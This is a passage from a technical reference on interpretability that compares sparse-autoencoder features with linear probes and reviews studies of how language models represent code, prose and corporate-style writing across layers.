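The mean difference ranks B first because of a single text. C ranks first on both Cohen's $d$ and the frequency ratio because it fires consistently, though very weakly. The count ranks A first, and A is the only feature whose activation is both large and consistent. A gets no credit on the frequency ratio, however, because it always fires at least a little. A and C tie on AUROC. Such ties are common at the top of the list for an easy contrast like code and prose, so a ranking by AUROC needs a second score to break them. A minimum activation will keep out features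 like C.

Ma and colleagues ranked features by $d$, checked the results with AUROC and activation frequency, and found them consistent. The choice of measure may therefore matter less with larger sets and a strong contrast than it does here. They also kept the sign of $d$, so their ranking includes only features for one side. Taking the absolute value, as Kantamneni and colleagues do with the mean difference, puts features for code and features for prose in the same list.

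### Difference in means and logistic regression

Two methods work on the residual stream directly and need no dictionary. The difference in means averages the vectors on each side and subtracts:

$$\mathbf{w} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{C} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{P}$$

The score of a new text is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is its average activation vector. Scoring each token and then averaging the scores would give the same result, because no step removes negative values.

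Logistic regression learns the weights instead. It estimates the probability that a text is code as

$$p(\text{code}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

and adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, normally with a penalty on large weights.

Logistic regression can discount noisy coordinates, which the difference in means can't do. Suppose two coordinates vary independently. The first has a mean that differs by 10 between code and prose, but its standard deviation within each set is 20. The second has a mean that differs by only 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference in means is the direction (10, 2), which mostly follows the noisy coordinate, and scores along it separate the sets with a $d$ of about 0.5. With plenty of texts and normally distributed coordinates, logistic regression would weight the second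 coordinate about 320 times as heavily as the first and reach a $d$ of about 4.

That flexibility makes overfitting likely when there are few texts. In a space as large as the residual stream, a linear classifier can almost always separate 20 points, even if their labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore almost no evidence that the classifier has found a real difference between the two sets. The difference in means has no weights to tune, so it is less likely to fit accidents of the sample, but its direction also needs testing on new texts.

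Each method yields one direction per layer rather than a list of features. The researcher can calculate Cohen's $d$ or AUROC for scores along that direction and plot the result beside the best SAE feature's.

### How SAE features compare with ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features improve classification on 113 binary tasks, such as recognising Python, C, HTML, front-page headlines or text written by ChatGPT. For each task they ranked the features of a Gemma Scope SAE by the absolute difference in mean activation between the two classes of training texts, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with ordinary probes, which applied logistic regression and four other standard classifiers to the whole residual stream vector. Most experiments used the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and up to 1,024 training texts.

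For each task, the researchers selected the method that did best on validation texts, so that test results wouldn't influence the choice. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. When SAE probes were available, they were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than without them. SAE probes also had no average advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts and 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase.

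Pooling raised the SAE probes' win rate, but much of the gain came from an unequal comparison. SAE probes on the last token beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. In a test on 60 of the tasks, SAE probes with maximum pooling beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the ordinary probes a learned weighting over all tokens, and the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%.

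Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable result. They summed each feature over a text's tokens, recorded only whether the sum exceeded 1, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting zeros and ones. On safety tasks such as detecting toxic text, this often beat a probe on the residual stream, though that probe used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same cut-off at 1 after maximum pooling and found that it worsened performance. Lamsiyah and colleagues say the two results don't necessarily contradict each other and caution against attributing the difference to pooling alone, because the studies also used different features and classifiers.

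Goodfire trained probes to detect personal information in synthetic messages, then tested them on real messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. SAE probes kept more of their performance on the real messages than ordinary probes did, which is relevant to anyone who uses a language model to write a contrast set. But SAE probes had no advantage on English-only data, and Goodfire was evaluating its own product.

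All these comparisons are limited because nobody knows which features the model really has. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from known features. Logistic regression detected when those features were present with a mean F1 score of 0.974 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect), while the best SAE reached about 0.88. An SAE can therefore do worse than logistic regression even when the activations are made of sparse features.

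The main reason to use SAE features in a study of code or corporate style is that they can be inspected one at a time. A feature that separated fake news from real news with an AUROC of 0.968 had the description "references to conspiracy theories and secretive organizations", which suggests how the two sets differ. An ordinary probe provides a benchmark for such a feature. If logistic regression reaches 0.98 on new texts and the best single feature reaches only 0.75, the activations contain information about the distinction that no single feature captures. Kantamneni and colleagues found that performance rose with the number of features on almost every task.

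### How many features would separate the sets by luck?

A dictionary of 16,384 features gives chance many opportunities. Take a feature that has nothing to do with code, and suppose that its activations on five code texts and five prose texts are all different. There are 252 equally likely ways to choose which five of the ten texts have the highest activations. In two of those, the five are all code or all prose, so the probability of perfect separation is

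$$\frac{2}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{2}{252} \approx 0.8\%$$

If all 16,384 features were like this and independent of one another, about 130 would separate the sets perfectly by chance. About 520 would reach an AUROC of at least 0.92 in one direction or the other. With bell-shaped activations, about 4,000 would have a Cohen's $d$ of at least 0.8 in size, the conventional threshold for a large effect.

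With ten texts on each side, the probability falls to 2/184,756, which gives an average of about 0.18 features per layer by chance. A search through 26 layers would still turn up between four and five on average, and a dictionary of 34 million features, like the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, would have about 370 in a single layer.

Real SAE features break both assumptions. Dependence between features leaves the expected number unchanged but makes the actual number more variable, because related features succeed or fail together. Ties at zero reduce the expected number, because a feature has to fire on at least five of the ten texts to separate five from the other five perfectly, and many features fire on fewer.

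With matched pairs, a researcher may accept any feature that is higher on the code version in every pair, or lower in every pair. This test is easier to pass than complete separation. With five pairs, a feature has a 2/32 probability of passing by chance, so about 1,024 of 16,384 features would pass. With ten pairs, about 32 would, and it takes about 20 pairs to bring the expected number well below one.

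The most direct remedy is to rank features on one group of texts and test the best ones on another. On average, only about 0.5 of the 130 lucky features would also separate five new texts a side in the same direction. Both members of a matched pair belong in the same group, or the two groups will share content. The ranking has to use the first group alone. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows this rule in cross-validation, which divides the training texts into five parts and holds out each in turn. It selects features afresh each time, using only the other four parts. It also compares 20 selected features with 20 randomly chosen active ones, which shows how much of the accuracy comes from the selection.

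Shuffling the labels estimates how well luck does on the actual features, with all their ties and dependence. The researcher reassigns "code" and "prose" at random, repeats the whole ranking, records the best score, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. For matched pairs, the shuffle swaps labels only within a pair. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles produce a best score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

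$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

*SeqMaestro* uses shuffles in this way to control the chance of even one false discovery. It also reports how many features pass a cut-off and roughly how many would pass if there were no signal. These two counts are easier to interpret than a p-value.

A researcher who wants a long list can tolerate some errors and control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected features. Geneticists do this when they test thousands of genes, and *Identification of significant features in DNA microarray data* (2013) describes the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $j$ at which $p_{(j)} \le \alpha j/N$, and accepts the features up to that position. With five texts in each set, no p-value can be below 2/252. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure would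 then need 1,301 perfectly separating features before it accepted any of them. With ten texts in each set, two would be enough.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives each feature a decoy, called a knockoff, that has similar correlations with the other features but adds no information about the label. A classifier can use either the feature or its decoy, and a feature passes if its weight exceeds the decoy's by a sufficient margin. Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features at one layer of Pythia-70M, a small model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 features passed, about 13 of which are expected to be false. The guarantee assumes an accurate model of how the activations are distributed, and Enkhbayar used a bell-shaped approximation, which fits poorly when most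 values are zero. Some of the other 75%, which the paper calls noise or spurious, may have missed the cut-off because their signal is weak or because the classifier put the weight on a similar feature.

None of this removes a confound, and neither does adding more texts. If every Python file is longer than every prose text, a length feature will separate 1,000 new pairs as well as it did the first ten. It will also score higher with the real labels than with any shuffled ones, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to length as well as to code. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature with an AUROC of about 0.99 on three tasks about news topics, and concluded that it was classifying the texts by length. Its automatic description mentioned "mathematical or programming notation", so someone comparing code with prose could easily have mistaken it for a code feature.

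### Comparing layers

Plotting the best score at each layer against depth can show where the distinction emerges. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies the 113 tasks at every layer. For each layer, it ranks features on the training texts, sets the classifier's penalty on a fifth of those texts, and measures performance on separate test texts. Even with this careful procedure, several differences between layers can change the shape of the curve.

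Each layer has its own dictionary, so feature 812 at layer 5 is unrelated to feature 812 at layer 6. Researchers have to match features across layers by their directions or by the texts on which they fire. One layer's SAE may have a single feature for code while the next splits code into separate features for Python, HTML and comments. The best single score then falls, although the residual stream may contain just as much information. SAEs can also differ in how many features are active. Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from SAEs that activate more features per token, so Gallifant and colleagues were right to choose the SAE closest to 100 active features per token at each layer.

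Activation sizes also change with depth. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so its vectors typically grow longer, and SAE activations grow with them unless the SAE rescales its inputs. Suppose a feature's activation on code is 0.8 at layer 3 and 8 at layer 20, and zero on prose at both. A threshold of 1 would count no code texts at layer 3 and all of them at layer 20, although the feature separates code from prose equally well at both. A fixed threshold therefore favours late layers, and so does the raw difference in means. Cohen's $d$ and AUROC don't change when all of a feature's activations are multiplied by ten. A researcher who prefers a count can set the threshold separately for each layer, for instance at the level that 5% of unrelated texts exceed.

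A layer may also score highest by chance. Picking the best of 26 layers is a multiple comparison, so the layer should be chosen using the training texts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes performed best at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, roughly halfway through each model, but the margin in Llama was slim. Gallifant and colleagues tried three depths per model and also found only slightly higher scores in the middle layers.

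For code, the greatest difficulty is likely to be that AUROC reaches its ceiling too easily. All nine combinations of probe and pooling that Kantamneni and colleagues compared had an AUROC between 0.997 and 1 in recognising C code. Brackets and semicolons are already in the input tokens, so a probe on averaged activations could score nearly as high at the start of the model as in the middle. AUROC would then be flat across layers, even if later layers represented code much more richly. Cohen's $d$ can keep rising after AUROC has reached 1, but a larger $d$ might reflect only a stronger response to brackets. A harder contrast, such as Python against pseudocode or scrambled Python, leaves more room for layers to differ.

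## What separates code from prose, and at which layers?

Code and prose seem to be distinguishable at every depth of a language model, but the difference changes from layer to layer. Low layers contain many units that respond to particular programming languages. In the middle layers, texts with related meanings tend to have similar activations even when they differ in form. In the last layers, the model must produce a next token that is valid in one language. Two informal studies searched for SAE features that separate code from other text, while larger studies of code models have examined neurons and whole activation vectors.

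### Seven categories of text in GPT-2 small

*Untangling an AI model's semantic associations* reports the first study in the series of blog posts about GPT-2 small discussed earlier. The researcher compiled ten short texts in each of seven categories with help from a language model, then encoded them with SAEs at layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 of GPT-2 small's 12.

For each category and layer, the researcher took the five features with the highest peak activation on the category's texts and gave each one a specialist score:

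$$\text{score} = n_{\text{in}} - n_{\text{out}}$$

Here $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of texts in the category on which the feature's activation exceeds 5.0, and $n_{\text{out}}$ is the same count for the other six categories combined. Scores range from 10, for a feature that exceeds the threshold on every text in the category and no others, to −60, for one that exceeds it on every text outside the category and none inside. The highest-scoring of the five features counted as the category's specialist if its score was above zero.

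| Category | Best scores | The researcher's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Math, Social | 5 to 10 | Distinctive marks: keywords, operators, emojis |
| Formal, Conversational | 1 to 2 | Ordinary prose that differs mainly in tone |
| Non-English | 1 to 2 | Marks that differ from one script to another |
| URLs | 1 to 2 | Marks that also occur in file paths and times |

The Python specialist, feature 15983, fired most strongly on `):` at the end of function and class definitions, on other closing parentheses, and on keywords such as `for`, `in` and `if`. The Math specialist, feature 22917, fired on operators such as `+` and `=`, regardless of what the surrounding expression meant. The researcher expected each feature to fire on the other category too, because Python contains arithmetic and equations contain parentheses.

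Catalogue labels are a poor substitute for this token-by-token inspection. Feature 12543 fired strongly on the Math texts at layer 6, and Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, labels it "special characters and symbols". Language models write most of these labels, so each one is only a hypothesis about what the feature represents. This one is plausible, but the previous section discussed a feature labelled "mathematical or programming notation" that turned out to track length.

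The low scores are weak evidence that a specialist exists. A feature scores 1 if it exceeds the threshold on a single formal text and on nothing else. The post reports a specialist for all seven categories at every layer, but for Formal and Conversational that may mean one or two texts out of ten, and the result was not checked on new texts. The number of categories with a specialist also depended on how the activations were processed. The first attempt found almost no specialists because it included padding and averaged the activations before encoding them. Removing the padding produced specialists for five categories at layer 6 and for all seven by layer 10. Encoding each token before averaging produced specialists for all seven at every layer.

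Scores for most categories rose with depth, but the threshold stayed at 5.0 at every layer. The highest activation rose from about 13 at layer 6 to about 37 at layer 11, so a feature had to reach 38% of the peak to count at layer 6 but only 14% at layer 11. Some of the apparent specialisation in later layers may come from this change of scale. The study also doesn't show where specialists first appear, because it includes no layer from the first half of the network.

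### The same content in different forms

The third post, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, separates form from content. It uses 688 texts in 241 matched sets. Most sets express the same thing in three forms, but the Python sets have only two, such as `def add(x, y): return x + y` and "Define function add that takes x and y and returns x plus y". The researcher ran the texts through GPT-2 small, at the same four layers as before, and through Gemma 2 9B, at layers 23, 30, 37 and 41 of 42. These layers again leave out the first half of each model.

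The researcher selected specialist features for every form of every topic, then measured the Jaccard overlap between the lists for two forms of the same topic, which is the share of all listed features that appear on both. Two lists of five that share one feature have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11. The mean overlap across all pairs was 0.151 in GPT-2 small and 0.181 in Gemma, or between one and two shared features out of five. Six of the 19 pairs in GPT-2 small shared no features, as did seven pairs in Gemma. The researcher scored each feature for one form without comparing it against the topic's other forms, so a feature for Python in any form could have ranked highly on both lists. The low overlap is therefore fairly good evidence that the most selective features depend on form.

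An overlap of 0.15 is far below 1 but well above chance, since two random lists of five from GPT-2 small's dictionary of 24,576 features would share only about 0.001 features on average. Some selected features evidently respond to a topic in more than one form. The average is weak evidence about code in particular, because only one of the 19 pairs compares Python with pseudocode, and three compare Spanish, French and German.

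The whole set of feature activations gave a different result. The researcher treated each text's SAE activations as one long vector and computed cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In both models, texts on the same topic in different forms were on average more similar than texts on different topics. The post gives two sets of values for this:

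| | GPT-2 small, same topic | GPT-2 small, different topics | Gemma, same topic | Gemma, different topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary table | 0.503 | 0.137 | 0.825 | 0.695 |
| Main text | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The gaps are similar in both versions, about 0.37 to 0.39 for GPT-2 small and 0.13 for Gemma, so the discrepancy doesn't reverse the result. A shuffling test gave p < 0.0001 for each model. The silhouette score, which compares a text's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, also favoured topic over form, though only by 0.042 in GPT-2 small and 0.080 in Gemma. Gemma's formal texts had a slightly negative score because they overlapped with the conversational ones.

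Shared words could explain part of the clustering. The Python function above and its pseudocode version both contain "add", "x" and "y", so counting words alone would group them together. The post doesn't control for this. It also reports that texts cluster by topic at every tested layer of GPT-2 small but only at the last tested layer of Gemma. The Gemma result conflicts with the evidence below that shared meaning is easiest to find around the middle layers. It may depend on Gemma's SAEs, since a single text activated between 7% and 38% of their features, compared with about 1% for GPT-2 small. With so many active features, raw cosine similarity is high for almost any two texts.

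I would treat these posts as careful exploratory work by one person. The author describes them as a way to learn the methods and claims only moderate confidence in the findings. The observation that selective features respond to the form of the text is plausible and easy to check. The claims about layer depth are much weaker, and removing the selected features changed the output in only a minority of tests.

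### Neurons for particular programming languages

Larger studies of code models usually examine neurons, the individual units of a layer's multilayer perceptron. Neurons are part of the model, so studying them doesn't require training a separate dictionary for each layer.

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, searched for neurons that respond selectively to one or a few of twelve languages: English and eleven programming languages, a group in which they include HTML. They used up to 50,000 Wikipedia articles or code files per language and studied two models with 32 layers each, Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B, which had extra training on code. For each neuron, they measured the probability $p^z$ that it is active on text in language $z$, rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1, and computed the entropy:

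$$H = -\sum_z \tilde p^z \log \tilde p^z$$

Entropy is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. If a neuron is active 60% of the time on Python and 3% of the time on each of Java and English, the rescaled probabilities are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and the entropy is 0.37. A neuron that is equally active on all three has an entropy of 1.10. Kargaran and colleagues kept neurons with low entropy that were also active more than about half the time on at least one language.

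Most of these neurons were in layers 0 to 4, with a smaller peak at layers 18 to 22, roughly two-thirds of the way up. Neurons selected for only one programming language were mostly in layers 29 to 31. This is consistent with low layers responding to marks that several languages share, such as braces and semicolons, and top layers preparing a token in one specific language. The two category studies left out these top layers, where language-specific neurons are most common.

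To check their selection of neurons, Kargaran and colleagues switched the neurons off and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In Llama 3.1, switching off one language's neurons generally raised perplexity most for that language. The effect was less specific for Java and C#, which resemble several other languages in the set. In CodeLlama, only the English neurons had a clearly specific effect. Code may therefore be easier to separate from English than programming languages are from each other. But the English texts were encyclopaedia articles and the code came from GitHub, so some "English" neurons may respond to encyclopaedic subjects.

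Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found the entropy method unreliable for code. They applied it to five programming languages in Llama 3.1 8B and tested the model on programming problems, counting a problem as solved if any of three attempts passed. Switching off the supposed JavaScript neurons raised JavaScript success from 41% to 47%. Their alternative score multiplies a neuron's activation by the sensitivity of the model's loss to that activation:

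$$\text{PLS}(n, L) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in D_L}\big[\,|a_n(s)| \cdot |\nabla_{a_n(s)}\mathcal{L}(s)|\,\big]$$

The average runs over code samples $s$ in language $L$. A neuron belongs to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its next highest score and ranks among the top 1%.

This method found 315 Go neurons in Llama. Switching them off reduced success on Go problems from 35% to 4%, while switching off 315 random neurons left it at 33%. The Python neurons were less specific. Switching them off reduced success on Python problems from 46% to 8%, but also reduced success on JavaScript problems from 41% to 9%. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, switching off its Python neurons barely affected JavaScript.

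The entropy results therefore show which neurons are selectively active, and the model may not need all of them. Yin and colleagues also found neurons that mattered for all five programming languages, and removing these reduced success to zero. They didn't compare code with prose, so the model could need these neurons for any text.

### Where programs with the same meaning look alike

Yin and colleagues then looked for layers that represent what a program does more than how it is written. They averaged each program's activations over its tokens and computed the cosine similarity between two versions of the program. In one test the second version had random variable names, and in the other it was a solution to the same problem in another programming language. Similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama's 32 layers and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen's 64.

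Yin and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to predict a token's grammatical role, such as part of a function definition or a loop. The probe's accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum at layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and rose again towards the output. They call the regions with high similarity and low grammatical accuracy "concept layers". In their account, the model first processes syntax, then uses a more abstract representation, and finally recovers the syntax needed to write code.

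The cosine values alone are weak support for this account because they have no baseline of unrelated programs. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between activations of randomly paired programs. The mean was at least 0.74 at every layer of CodeLlama and at least 0.94 in StarEncoder, another model. Two inputs can therefore have a high raw similarity just because they went through the same model.

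Diera and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average activation over all the programs. They also compared only programs of similar length and subtracted the similarity between solutions to unrelated problems. Solutions to the same problem in different languages still resembled each other more than unrelated solutions did, and the difference was greatest in the intermediate to late layers. These better-controlled results still support the idea of shared representations well inside the network, though their exact location varies with the model and the method.

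Kargaran and colleagues found a later peak. For each code snippet, they looked for the closest match among snippets in another programming language and measured how often that match was the snippet's own translation. The share of correct matches rose through most of the network and averaged about 0.9 near the top. The snippets came from a website whose translations keep the same variable names and often the same comments, so shared words probably made the matching easier.

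### English words inside Python

Similarity between programming languages doesn't establish any similarity between code and English. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that code and English are similar inside a model. It proposes that a model represents different kinds of input in a shared space, which is easiest to interpret through the model's dominant training language, usually English.

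For code, they relied on the logit lens. A language model normally multiplies its last layer's vector by an output matrix $O$ to obtain a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ from an earlier layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(O\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)$$

The most probable tokens then indicate which output words the intermediate vector is closest to.

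Wu and colleagues examined how Llama-2 processed 6,923 commas in Python code, most of which separated items in lists. After the last comma in `[1.0, 2.0,`, the code continues with a number, but an English list might continue with "and". In the middle layers, the comma's vector was closer to "and" than to the token that came next, and in the final layers it was closer to the next token. The word "and" also scored higher than "or" and "not". All three are Python keywords, so being a keyword can't explain why "and" scored highest.

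A second test used 540 arguments of function calls. A function's arguments have names, such as `start`, `end` and `step` in Wu and colleagues' example of Python's `range`, but a programmer calling the function writes values in their place. Before an argument, the model's representations in the early and middle layers were closer to the argument's name, and those in the final layers were closer to the value or expression in the code.

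Wu and colleagues also edited the activations to test whether this affects the output. At layer 17, they added the output vector for "start" minus the one for "end" at the opening parenthesis of 159 calls of the form `range(end)`. With a strong enough edit, the model wrote `range(0, end)` instead in up to 67% of cases. An English word's vector can therefore redirect code generation predictably, although the test covers only one function in one model.

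These results concern specific words at specific positions, not whole functions. Wu and colleagues considered using Python functions and their English specifications as matched pairs, but found the correspondence too abstract and inexact to produce similar representations.

Later work extended the logit lens results to more languages. Kargaran and colleagues had their two models translate code between seven programming languages, with four worked examples in the prompt. English words and programming keywords had almost no probability in the first half of the network. From about layer 15, their probability rose above that of the correct next token, then fell as the correct token became more probable. In one translation from Java to Rust, the lens showed "range", "interval" and "until" where Rust uses two dots. English words outnumbered keywords from any programming language, but that comparison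 favours English because its vocabulary is far larger.

### Is one programming language central?

Many researchers had asked whether code models have a pivot programming language that other languages pass through, as Wu and colleagues describe for English. Earlier studies based on similarity measures suggested C-like languages or Go, while those based on model behaviour suggested Python, which models sometimes write even when told to use another language.

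Diera and colleagues argued that solution length had distorted the similarity measures. In their 7,735 solutions to programming-contest problems, the average Python solution had 279 characters and the average Rust solution 1,705. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rank correlation between a language's average solution length and its similarity to English reached an absolute value of 0.96. They therefore kept only solutions of 200 to 800 characters and subtracted the average activation before comparing.

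With these controls, no programming language was central in all three models. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were consistently closest to English problem descriptions, and Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest away. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain this order, because Java shared the most words with the descriptions. A contrast set that uses only Python may therefore understate how far code in general is from prose.

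They also tested whether activations for a problem in one language can identify the same problem in another. For each pair, they mapped both languages into the space of a third by subtracting each language's average and applying a rotation learned from other problems. They then ranked 100 candidate solutions by similarity and averaged 1/rank for the correct one. Random ranking would give about 0.05. The best average was 0.22 between programming languages, and 0.14 from English descriptions to code, with Ruby as the intermediate space. This suggests that activations for English descriptions and code share some content, but the match is weak by this measure.

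### Shared content plus a marker

The results seem to conflict. The category studies found features that detect code by its marks, while Wu and colleagues found code close to English words. Both can be true of the same layer if an activation vector contains one part for content and another for form:

$$\mathbf{x}_\ell(c, f) \approx \mathbf{u}_\ell + \mathbf{s}_\ell(c) + \mathbf{m}_\ell(f)$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_\ell$ is common to all texts at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{s}_\ell(c)$ depends on the content $c$, and $\mathbf{m}_\ell(f)$ is a marker for the form $f$, such as Python or English. For a matched pair, the first two terms cancel:

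$$\mathbf{x}_\ell(c, \text{Python}) - \mathbf{x}_\ell(c, \text{English}) \approx \mathbf{m}_\ell(\text{Python}) - \mathbf{m}_\ell(\text{English})$$

The pair can have very similar activations overall and still differ in a consistent direction.

This invented three-dimensional example uses the two tasks from the crossed design and leaves out the common term for now. Let sorting be $(3, 0, 0)$ and billing $(0, 3, 0)$, and let the marker add $k$ to the third coordinate for Python and subtract $k$ for English. The table gives cosine similarities for a strong marker and a weak one.

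| | $k = 3$ | $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting in Python, sorting in English | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sorting in Python, billing in Python | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Third coordinate separates Python from English | Perfectly | Perfectly |

The texts group by form when the marker is strong and by content when it is weak. A probe on the third coordinate is perfectly accurate in both cases. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the largest terms in the vector, while a separation score can detect a small term if it is consistent.

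Raw similarities can all be high because of the common term. Adding a shared component of length 10 in a fourth dimension raises the two values for $k = 1$ from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.98 and 0.92. Subtracting the average activation, as Diera and colleagues did, removes that component.

Their probes also support the distinction between content and marker. A linear probe could identify a program's language almost perfectly at nearly every layer, and a probe for the type of problem did best around the middle of CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. The language is therefore still easy to decode at the layers where the program's content is most accessible. This is compatible with the fall in grammatical accuracy that Yin and colleagues found in the middle layers, because a model can still encode that a text is Python while the role of each token becomes harder to decode.

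The equation is an approximation. If it were exact, subtracting each language's average would remove the marker and leave the same content vector in every language. Matching a problem description to its solution would then be nearly perfect without any rotation. The score of 0.14 is far below that, although some of the shortfall may come from having few examples to learn the rotations, and from descriptions that don't specify an algorithm. Content and form probably also interact, as they do for a feature that fires only on the token `sorted`.

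The marker itself is likely to have several parts. Python's could combine a part common to all programming languages with a part for Python alone:

$$\mathbf{m}_\ell(\text{Python}) = \mathbf{k}_\ell + \mathbf{r}_\ell(\text{Python})$$

Comparing Python with English can't separate these parts, and a feature for `):` could account for much of the difference. To find $\mathbf{k}_\ell$, a representation of code in general, a researcher needs several programming languages on the code side, including some that don't use Python's punctuation. A direction found from Python and Java should then also separate Ruby from English on held-out tasks.

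## What separates corporate-style text from authentic text, and at which layers?

No published study seems to have compared corporate text with authentic text inside a language model. Researchers have studied similar contrasts, including formal against informal prompts, a person's own writing against a model's, and human against machine translation. Each only partly resembles the contrast between a company's layoff notice and an employee's message. The results of these studies suggest that the middle layers are the best place to look, and that a search there is more likely to find several relevant features than a single one for corporate style.

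### Formality and the word "corporate"

Formality is the most obvious ingredient of corporate style. The researcher who replaced the "Immigration is" prompts with longer ones compared formal with informal prompts, along with four other contrasts, in Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model. Each side of a contrast had ten prompts, and the SAEs had about 16,000 features. Formal and informal prompts shared few active features, significantly fewer than positive and negative prompts did. The Jaccard overlap between the features active on the two sides was 0.28 to 0.29 for positive against negative and for animate against inanimate prompts, compared with 0.102 for abstract against concrete and 0.083 for social against non-social.

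These contrasts involved largely different features, although the researcher had expected some of them to be versions of each other, with formality perhaps a form of abstractness. Corporate style tends to be formal, abstract and upbeat at once, so a contrast set that mixes these properties could produce separate features for each and none for corporate style itself.

The researcher wondered whether the separation came from large vocabulary differences between the prompts, and hadn't yet removed any features to see whether the model used them. The overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how many features two sets of formal prompts on different subjects would share. Even if formal and conversational texts share few features, that doesn't mean any one feature represents formality. In GPT-2 small, the best specialist scores for the two kinds of text were only 1 to 2 out of 10. Formal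 texts about law, medicine and banking might each activate features that conversational texts don't, but have none of those features in common.

The Gemma study also measured feature overlap by layer, but reported the trend only for abstract and concrete prompts. The two kinds of prompt shared nearly half their features at layer 5 of 18, were mostly separate by layer 9, and overlapped even less at layers 12 and 15. It is unclear whether formality follows the same pattern.

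A search for "corporate" on Neuronpedia finds a different kind of feature, at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, with the automatic label "the term 'corporate' and its variations". Neuronpedia lists "sponsorship", "executives", "restructuring" and "espionage" among the tokens this feature makes more probable, and all of them could follow the word "corporate". The feature would probably activate on an employee's complaint that "I'm sick of corporate restructuring", but probably not on a layoff notice that never used the word.

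A feature in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B (layer 31) looks closer to a style. Neuronpedia labels it "corporate jargon and terms related to business solutions and efficiency". It raises the probability of "optimized", "streamlined" and "seamless", and lowers that of "vaguely", "ostensibly" and "somewhat". It fires on 0.895% of tokens, about 20 times the rate of the GPT-2 feature, though the two rates come from different models and text collections.

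Even so, the words this feature promotes belong to sales copy. The layoff notice at the start of this reference is guarded and doesn't contain "seamless" or any similar word. The feature makes "somewhat" and "presumably" less likely, so it is a poor candidate for detecting evasiveness. A feature in the last layer may also reflect the choice of the next word more than the style of the text so far. GPT-4o mini wrote the label, so a researcher would still need to test the label on real announcements.

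### Human writing against a model's

The nearest published stand-in for authentic style comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*. They started with texts that people had really written, such as headlines and tweets, each with a prompt that could have produced it. GPT-3.5 then answered the same prompts without any information about the user, which gave a supposedly neutral version of each text. The researchers ran both versions through Llama 2 7B Chat and averaged the difference between their activations at the last token:

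$$\mathbf{s}_{u,\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathbf{h}_\ell(x_i, y_i) - \mathbf{h}_\ell(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is user $u$'s own text and $\hat{y}_i$ is the neutral version. The result is a style vector for that user at layer $\ell$. Zhang and colleagues also trained a linear probe for each user to tell the two kinds of text apart. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.85 at every layer and rose with depth. Adding the style vector to the model's activations worked best from about layer 15 of 32 onwards.

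In every pair, a person wrote one text and GPT-3.5 wrote the other. The style vector therefore mixes two things:

$$\mathbf{s}_{u,\ell} \approx \mathbf{a}_\ell + \mathbf{v}_{u,\ell}$$

The first term is the difference between people's texts in general and GPT-3.5's, and the second is specific to the user. A probe could score well using only the first. Averaging many users' style vectors would estimate $\mathbf{a}_\ell$, and subtracting that average from each user's vector would estimate how that user differs from the others.

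Using only the last token is also risky because the style vector will include any difference between how users' headlines and GPT-3.5's headlines end. The punctuation feature that Kantamneni and colleagues found is an example of the same problem.

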